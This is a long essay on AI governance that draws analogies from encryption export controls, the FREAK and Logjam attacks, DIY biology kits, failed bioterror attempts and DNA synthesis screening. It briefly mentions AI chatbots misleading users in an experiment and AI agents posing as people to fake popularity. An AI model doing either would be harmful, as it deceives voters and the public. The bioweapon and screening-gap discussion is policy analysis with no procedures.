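In that experiment, the researchers knew whom the model had misled and about what. Luther's opponents also knew what he had written, because they could buy the pamphlet and answer it line by line. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so a political rival can't tell which false claim a voter heard. Fake accounts cause a different problem. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in Science in 2026 that groups of AI agents posing as ordinary people could make a fringe opinion look popular. A good rebuttal can answer an argument, but it does much less to change a reader's impression of what everyone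 else thinks.

When a propagandist runs an open-weight model on his own computers, no chatbot company can close his account, so the best remaining place to intervene is usually the social network where he posts.

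## Why did controls on encryption fail, and what followed?

Encryption hides a message from anyone who lacks the key, so a government that intercepts it may learn only that someone sent it, whereas sixteenth-century censors could read the pamphlets they wanted to suppress. The United States restricted exports of encryption for about fifty years. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the policy succeeded for forty of those years and then collapsed. Diffie and Landau both worked for a computer company with an interest in looser rules, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent the kind of encryption that made the old rules hard to maintain.

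### Doubling the attacker's work

A key is a secret number that determines how a computer scrambles a message. An attacker without it can try every possible key in turn, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. A key is made of bits, each 0 or 1, so one more bit doubles the number of keys to try. The figures in the table are for an attacker who tries a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
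|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

A billion attackers sharing the work, each testing a billion keys per second, would need nearly 800 times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. On average, they would find the right one in half that time.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so the user hardly notices the difference. They also showed that a defender can keep up with the falling price of computing by using modestly longer keys. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break keys about 14 bits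 longer after twenty years. They thought 75 bits were enough in 1995, so they recommended 90 for new systems whose secrets had to last another twenty years.

This arithmetic covers only brute force. Nobody can be certain from studying a cipher that it has no mathematical shortcut, and an attacker could steal the key, guess a password or read the message on the recipient's phone. Shortcuts are a particular problem for public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely over a line that others can tap. Online shopping depends on it. Every public-key system known in 1996 had some shortcut, so Blaze and colleagues advised making the keys for these systems at least ten times as long.

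### From munition to ordinary software

After the Second World War, American officials classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate license for each customer, and officials could refuse one even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere. These rules bothered few people, because hardly anyone except governments wanted encryption.

In the 1970s, businesses began to need encryption for data sent between computers, and academics invented public-key encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain the research. It tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the work, according to Vermeer (2024) in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. An NSA employee also warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export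 law, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The NSA then hoped that a committee of academics would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion.

The government had more success controlling products. The typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad, and engineers found it hard to add security to a finished product. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that their version was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that export rules thus limited strong encryption inside the United States, where a direct ban seemed politically unfeasible.

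In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a leading encryption company agreed on quicker approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. At the time, a personal computer could find such a key in about a month. Blaze and colleagues calculated that by late 1995 a $400 circuit board could do it in five hours, and $300,000 worth of custom chips in a fifth of a second. Even so, weak encryption could hinder intelligence agencies if enough people used it, because equipment that intercepts messages in bulk has only a fraction of a second to select which ones to record.

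In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not objected. Officials had already drawn an odd distinction in 1994, when they ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but that a diskette holding the same programs required a license.

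In 1993 the government tried key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Its Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, but two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a device, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. Few people bought it. Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The same year, Congress required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, and that law lasted. Nearly every call passed through a telephone company, but anyone with a computer could write or copy an encryption program, so encryption had no similar chokepoint.

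Congress had also asked the National Research Council for a study. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and many had been government officials, so critics expected the committee to support the controls. Instead, it concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the harms, and that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. The members with clearances added that classified details were not essential to the argument. The committee still wanted some controls, and recommended easy export for 56-bit products, with a limit that rose as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reports that it also proposed more research money and penalties for using encryption in crimes.

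The Clinton administration retreated slowly. For 1997 and 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways of recovering keys for the government. By then customers wanted 128 bits. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Officials had once said that no encryption products existed outside the United States. Schneier (1999) complained in *International Cryptography* that, after several studies found hundreds, officials argued that the foreign products were no good.

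Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online. A federal district court ruled for him, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first and the rehearing never took place. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

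In September 1999, as a bill to relax the controls headed to the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. He was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Under the rules of January 2000, key length hardly mattered. Companies could export mass-market products after a single review, and people who published free source code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a license.

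Commerce probably did more than pressure from the courts to end the controls, though Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, attribute the change to court rulings and executive action. Diffie and Landau write that the internet created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore, and that open-source software often had no single manufacturer to regulate. The US government also wanted to buy strong commercial products for its own use. European governments became less willing to follow American policy after learning how widely the United States and its partners intercepted commercial satellite traffic. The European Union ended most of its own controls in June 2000, and the United States matched the change a month later.

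### What the controls achieved and what they cost

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who may have worried the NSA most, could still get it. The NSA listened mainly to foreign governments, so decades of easier eavesdropping may have been very valuable to it, but outsiders can't judge how valuable because the results are secret. There is some evidence that American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors. The controls also weakened security in the United States and left many programmers with a lasting distrust of the NSA.

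The controls left behind a security weakness that came to light fifteen years after they ended. Before a browser and a website exchange private data, they agree on a method of encryption. In the 1990s engineers had included a weak "export-grade" option for foreign customers, and many systems still accepted it long after anyone needed it. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick both ends into using the export-grade option, then break the weak key with about $100 of rented computing. In May another team described Logjam, a similar attack that initially worked on about 8% of the million most popular websites.

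Export-grade encryption caused trouble again in 2023, when researchers published flaws in a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries. Designers had weakened one of the standard's ciphers so that it could be sold abroad, reducing its 80-bit key to 32 bits. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 32-bit key takes about four seconds. Some police forces used radios with this cipher, so eavesdroppers could understand their communications.

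### What criminals gained

The officials who warned that criminals would use encryption were right. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files with the same kind of mathematics that protects bank customers, then demand money for the key. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, not counting the cost of closed hospitals and lost work. Tighter export rules would probably not have helped much, because a gang needs only a published algorithm and someone who can program. Ransomware became a large business only after cryptocurrency gave gangs a convenient way to collect the money.

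Encryption also hides the sexual abuse of children. Messaging companies can scan ordinary messages for known abuse pictures, but not messages with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Reports to the American clearinghouse for such material fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new practice of combining related reports, but the clearinghouse has linked part of it to Meta's encryption of Messenger. If that is right, part of the drop reflects abuse that continued but was no longer detected.

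Nobody knows how many investigations have failed because of encryption. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Counts of failed wiretaps can be too low, since police may not request a wiretap they expect to be useless.

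### How police adapted

An encrypted message has to be decrypted before anyone can read it, so police can sometimes get it from the reader's device. In 2013 FBI agents followed Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, to a San Francisco library. Two agents staged a quarrel behind him while another took his laptop, which was still unlocked. Police also buy tools that exploit flaws in locked phones.

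In 2020 French and Dutch investigators infiltrated the whole network of EncroChat, a service that sold encrypted phones to thousands of criminals, and copied messages from the phones themselves. By mid-2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 resulting arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom. Criminals bought more than 12,000 of its phones, and police read about 27 million messages before revealing the operation in June 2021.

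Encryption usually leaves metadata exposed, including records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Diffie and Landau think these records have been more useful against terrorists than listening to calls. They cite al-Qaeda members whom investigators caught through their supposedly anonymous mobile phones. Osama bin Laden stopped using his phone in late 2001 because American intelligence was tracking it.

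These methods have made encryption more manageable than its opponents feared, at least where police already have a suspect or a criminal network to investigate. They do much less to find an abuser nobody suspects. They also carry risks, because police who rely on a flaw in a phone have a reason not to tell the manufacturer about it.

### The dispute in Britain and the European Union

The UK and the EU entered 2026 without settling how much access the state should have to encrypted data. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups stored online. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. Britain's Online Safety Act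 also lets the regulator require companies to look for abuse material in private messages. Ministers have said the regulator will not use this power on encrypted messages until a technically feasible method exists.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position and began negotiating with the Parliament. A temporary exemption from privacy law, which let companies scan voluntarily, was due to expire in April 2026. The Commission has separately promised a plan for lawful access to encrypted data.

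Cryptographers object that access built for the police can also let in criminals and foreign spies. Child protection groups reply that a company which encrypts everything has chosen not to know about abuse on its own service. Scanning pictures on the user's phone before encryption would avoid weakening the cipher, but it would still let someone else inspect private messages. A government could also later add other kinds of pictures to the list the scan checks for.

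### When AI finds a shortcut

The defender's advantage in encryption lasts only until someone finds a shortcut for breaking it. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on unproven mathematical assumptions, which AI might overturn. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

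The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had already told the US government, and on December 2 the NSA urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption. These newer standards are designed to resist any future quantum computer large enough to break today's public-key systems. They use different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them.

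The replacements are also open to question. On November 30 Anthropic had published a separate attack, discovered by AI, on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist, but the company said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

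The two announcements were easy to confuse, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that one official felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) cautions that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the systems built on it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such discoveries make encryption stronger, because people can trust a cipher only after experts have attacked it and failed. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers share this view.

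Her argument works best for messages not yet sent. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Replacing a cipher cannot protect a message that a spy has already copied. An encryption system therefore has to stay secure for as long as its users' secrets matter, which may be decades for medical records or the names of informants.

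For future messages, the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can replace their existing encryption. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for post-quantum encryption from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and utilities with old equipment may take much longer, and some devices can't be updated.

The companies' handling of the discovery resembles the voluntary review that the academics' committee proposed to the NSA decades ago. Their approach gives defenders a head start because both companies are American and chose to cooperate. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside a few laboratories or one country. A rival who finds the same shortcut may use it in secret.

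### Are model weights like encryption software?

Open model weights spread as easily as PGP did, and many open models run on ordinary computers, so a government cannot control them by watching for unusual equipment. Publishers of weights can also argue, as Bernstein did, that the First Amendment protects publication. Their argument looks weaker than his because the judges who sided with him reasoned that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way.

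One programmer could write PGP at home, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. A government may therefore have some control over who trains new models, even if it cannot recall a model already released. Vermeer finds that controls usually work better on physical assets than on information, and advises caution about governing AI the way the United States governed encryption.

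The most important difference, which supporters of AI controls point to, is that encryption mostly shields its user, while AI can also be used to attack other people. A criminal who encrypts his messages becomes harder to catch, but he does not make anyone else's messages easier to read. Wide access to encryption could therefore make nearly everyone safer even though criminals had it too.

American officials wanted to deny strong encryption to foreign adversaries, but the resulting export-grade flaws left ordinary users with weaker protection, while determined adversaries found other sources. A rule that made popular AI models refuse all questions about hacking could have a similar effect, since honest programmers would lose help with their own security and skilled attackers could use an open model. Refusing to explain how to make a dangerous virus would do the public much less harm, because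 very few people have a legitimate need to know.

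## Why have cheap genetic engineering kits not led to attacks?

Companies have sold home genetic engineering kits for more than a decade, often for a few hundred dollars, and no one is known to have used one to attack another person. People who expect AI to do little for biological attackers often cite this record.

A typical kit holds a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, a small ring of DNA and the supplies for inserting the DNA into the bacteria. If the experiment works, the bacteria glow or change color. The Lovepost describes one home unit, Amino Labs' DNA Playground, that replaces the incubator, heat bath and ice bucket such work used to require. Community laboratories such as Genspace in New York offer molecular biology classes and better equipment.

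A hobbyist starts with a safe microbe and follows someone else's tested design. An attacker needs a dangerous pathogen, the skill to keep it alive without infecting himself, and a way to make other people ill. A kit supplies none of these. According to Akst, in *Don't Fear DIYbio*, a 2013 report from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that amateur biologists were unlikely to pose a serious threat. *DIY biology a risk in the making* objects that amateurs can learn, since community laboratories bring beginners together with trained scientists and offer practical workshops. That is true, but others there may notice if something is wrong.

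### Reading DNA and writing it

Two prices matter here, and they have fallen at very different rates. *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) charts the price of reading DNA, using figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. By the institute's count, reading a million letters cost about $5,300 in 2001 and a little over half a cent in 2022, so the price halved about once a year.

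The price of writing DNA, or making a chosen sequence from chemicals, has fallen much more slowly. Scientists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Washington think tank IFP. That price halved about every three years, but the real fall was smaller if the 2002 figure covered more than materials.

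The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson has tracked the prices of reading and writing DNA for more than twenty years. Synthesis.cc's *On DNA and Transistors* explains why writing DNA did not follow the path of computer chips. A company orders many versions of a gene while designing a product, but once it has the final version, living cells copy it for free. The market has therefore been small, with worldwide sales of synthetic genes estimated at $137 million in 2014. Carlson also warns that suppliers have often sold DNA for less than it cost them to make, so the price is an imperfect guide to the technology. His *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) reports that no new performance figures for commercial synthesizers had appeared since 2008.

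Writing DNA matters more than reading it for misuse, because reading a pathogen's genome doesn't produce the pathogen. But even the price of writing DNA may be a poor guide to how hard an attack is. A well-funded group could have paid 2002 prices, so if money had been the main obstacle, such groups would have had little trouble carrying out an attack.

### Few attackers, or attackers who fail?

The absence of attacks has three plausible explanations: few people want to carry one out, those who do lack the skill and materials, or the world has been lucky over a fairly short time.

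People who want to kill strangers usually choose a gun, a bomb or a vehicle, but some have tried biological weapons. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Al-Qaeda also tried to develop anthrax. None of these attackers is known to have used genetic engineering.

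The most ambitious of them was Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult made large quantities of material and released it several times in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993. The releases appear to have harmed no one, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous microbe, and would probably have failed at a later step if it had.

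The cult lacked tacit knowledge, among other things. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed imprisoned members, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult did succeed with chemistry, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, Fox News reported.

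Governments have also struggled to develop biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied programs including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa, and found that success depended on how managers organized the work and whether scientists could learn from one another, as well as on information and expertise. Secrecy makes such learning harder, because people who hide their work from colleagues can't easily get help with it. Still, a large organization with enough time can evidently overcome these obstacles. The Soviet Union produced biological weapons on a large scale, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979.

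The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people who already had the pathogen, the equipment and years of practice.

This record suggests that a lack of skill and materials has been a large part of the explanation, since Aum had motive and money and still failed. Rosenau (2001) similarly concluded that a deadly biological attack may be much harder than governments had suggested. But Aum is a single, very unusual case. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and Danzig's team stressed that Aum persisted and eventually succeeded with sarin. Aum also had plenty of time to learn. After neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of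 its buildings, police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

The difficulty of making biological weapons also weakens the motive to try, because attackers prefer weapons they expect to work. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded after repeated failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. If biological weapons became easier to make, more attackers might choose them, so the small number of past attempts may be a poor guide to how many there would be then.

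### How little a quiet record shows

The remaining explanation is luck. No known attacker has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, according to IFP. If we count from 2002, when scientists built the poliovirus genome, that is 24 years without a known case. The table shows how likely such a record would be at various levels of risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk stayed constant.

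| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 24 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% |

By the usual statistical standard, 24 years without an attack rule out only an annual risk above about 12%. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely would now put the odds at only about 55–45 in favor of the lower one, even though the risks differ tenfold.

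The actual record is even weaker evidence, because writing DNA was expensive and difficult in the early years, and home kits have been common for perhaps half the period it covers. Dynamite was also on sale for more than a decade before the bombing campaigns of 1881.

The lack of recorded attacks with home genetic engineering kits is good evidence that the kits do not enable petty attacks, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If a kit made it easy to poison a neighbor or a rival, one of its many buyers would probably have done so by now. Waiting for a small attack before restricting AI has the same problem, because a lack of small attacks would be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

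### Where governments can step in

Some countries control the hobby itself. In 2017 German authorities warned that anyone doing genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory risked a fine of up to 50,000 euros or three years in prison. The warning surprised hobbyists (Kolodziejczyk and Malone, 2018). The United States has no such ban. Since 2020 California has required sellers of gene therapy kits to warn customers not to use the kits on themselves, but this addresses accidents more than attacks.

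American police took a harsher approach at first. In 2004 the FBI investigated the Buffalo artist Steve Kurtz, who kept harmless bacteria at home for his work, on suspicion of bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The FBI later sent agents to meet amateur biologists, so that members of community laboratories would know whom to call if a newcomer worried them. Genetic Literacy Project's *From bioterror to bioerror* (2020) cites research showing that 92% of these hobbyists work in community laboratories, many of which follow a code of ethics from 2011. Outreach costs little and doesn't restrict the hobby, but it can miss someone who plans an attack at home.

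An attacker needs a pathogen more than a kit, and rules control access to pathogens. American laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed microbes and toxins must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who have access. Congress strengthened these rules after the anthrax letters. They make theft harder but do less to stop a trusted insider. They also cover listed viruses built from synthetic DNA, but someone who builds one in secret is unlikely to register.

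DNA suppliers are a chokepoint for that route. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a plausible reason for placing it. A seller of ordinary glassware can check the customer too, but can't infer the customer's purpose from the product. IFP's writers and their partners examined more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

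### How complete is DNA screening?

The largest suppliers first regulated themselves, forming a consortium in 2009 with a shared screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government then issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), but a 2025 executive order reversed that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

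Screening of DNA orders is still incomplete. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, with a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and about a tenth in the European Union. Several teams have tested suppliers by placing orders that a good system should stop. A 2025 study found that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that unpublished tests confirmed the general finding. The writers helped with one of those tests, and their employer funds companies that work on screening.

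Companies have little reason to improve screening on their own, because it costs money, its benefits go mostly to other people, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. Checking customers is the expensive part. One study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and argues that this would be enough. It compares screening to hidden radio trackers in cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted the trackers, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison slightly overstates how well screening would work, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, but someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once. Unlike the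 trackers, patchy screening achieves almost nothing in IFP's own model, and protection improves quickly only after coverage passes 50 or 60%.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that restores and strengthens the funding requirement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order above a short minimum length, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software rather than rely on companies' claims about it. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

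The new US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so it misses most hobbyists. Suppliers with both kinds of customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money for all this work. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks some of its key terms are too vague.

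Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. An *Open Letter* (2026), published by GEN in June and signed by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, also calls for mandatory screening. The EU, the UK and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that suppliers abroad may adopt American standards anyway to keep American customers. IFP knows of one German supplier that has done so.

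Benchtop synthesizers could weaken this chokepoint because they make DNA inside the laboratory that owns them, where no outside supplier sees the order. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines are on course to make longer sequences. The new policy requires certified machines to block any job that approved screening software has not authorized, much as New York's law would require 3D printers to block gun parts. This method suits DNA better than gun parts. A harmless bracket may look like part of a gun, but only a small fraction of the 1,400 or so microbes that cause human disease could start a pandemic, and experts know many of their sequences.

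The rule applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange older ones but don't have to, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall pointed out to Science. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also warn that new laboratory methods and AI agents are making current screening less reliable, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well.

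### Does AI supply the missing skill?

If a lack of skill stopped most would-be attackers, the history of genetics kits is reassuring about AI only as long as AI doesn't supply that skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025 and involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five safe tasks, which together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the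 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through nearly every stage. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

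So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps, so its completion rates don't show how many novices could make a virus on their own.

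Some details complicate the usual account of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn manual skills better by watching. But more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while the 2026 models it tested were more accurate. Bad advice therefore caused some of the difficulty in 2025 that had seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

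Newer assessments show that models are much stronger but don't settle what a novice could do with them. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. They also did well on practical computer tasks, though those results were less conclusive. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as novices with only the internet. A good plan helps, but many people in the Massachusetts trial failed at the lab work itself.

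The models seem weaker at judgment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from the laboratories' actual decisions. They did much better after a one-sentence hint, so they often had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. OpenAI tests its models on routine laboratory data for a similar reason. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that such work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images.

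Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI will remove the barrier. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarized, she argues that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Writers at IFP, which helped fund the Massachusetts trial, expect the opposite and would bet that the trial will be the last of its kind to find no clear effect. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards to their most capable models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk.

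The evidence supports a position between these views. AI has probably made laboratory work easier for beginners, but the 2025 trial is too old and too small to show by how much. Even good advice doesn't supply a pathogen, a laboratory or practical skill, so controls on materials still matter. A small amount of help from AI could still be serious if many people attempted attacks, because each successful attack could do so much damage.

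### Why the defender is slow

Programmers can fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of computers in a day. Stopping a new disease takes longer, because defenders have to detect it, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and inject people one at a time, while the disease keeps spreading. Suppose 100 people are infected when doctors notice a new disease, and cases double every week. Governments and vaccine makers hope eventually to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. If they managed that and nothing else slowed the disease, about 2 million people would have caught it before the first dose.

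The response to COVID-19 was the fastest in history, but still much slower than that. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine that December. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies, according to IFP. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

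Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can help defenders as to how it threatens them. AI may well find better vaccines and spot outbreaks sooner. But designing the COVID vaccine took days. Most of the time went into testing, manufacturing and delivering it, and AI will have more trouble speeding up a clinical trial or a vaccination campaign.

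For this reason, Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue for better detection, attribution and response. They reason that attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail or be caught. This might discourage a government, but probably not a cult that wants the world to end. Cleaner indoor air and good masks work even against a disease that nobody has identified yet, if someone has installed the filters and stored the masks before it arrives.

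## Is AI image forgery the same problem as photo editing?

The usual reason for expecting society to cope with AI forgery as it coped with photo editing is that people who know forgers alter photographs are harder to fool with an altered one. Hearing about a virus, by contrast, doesn't make anyone immune to it.

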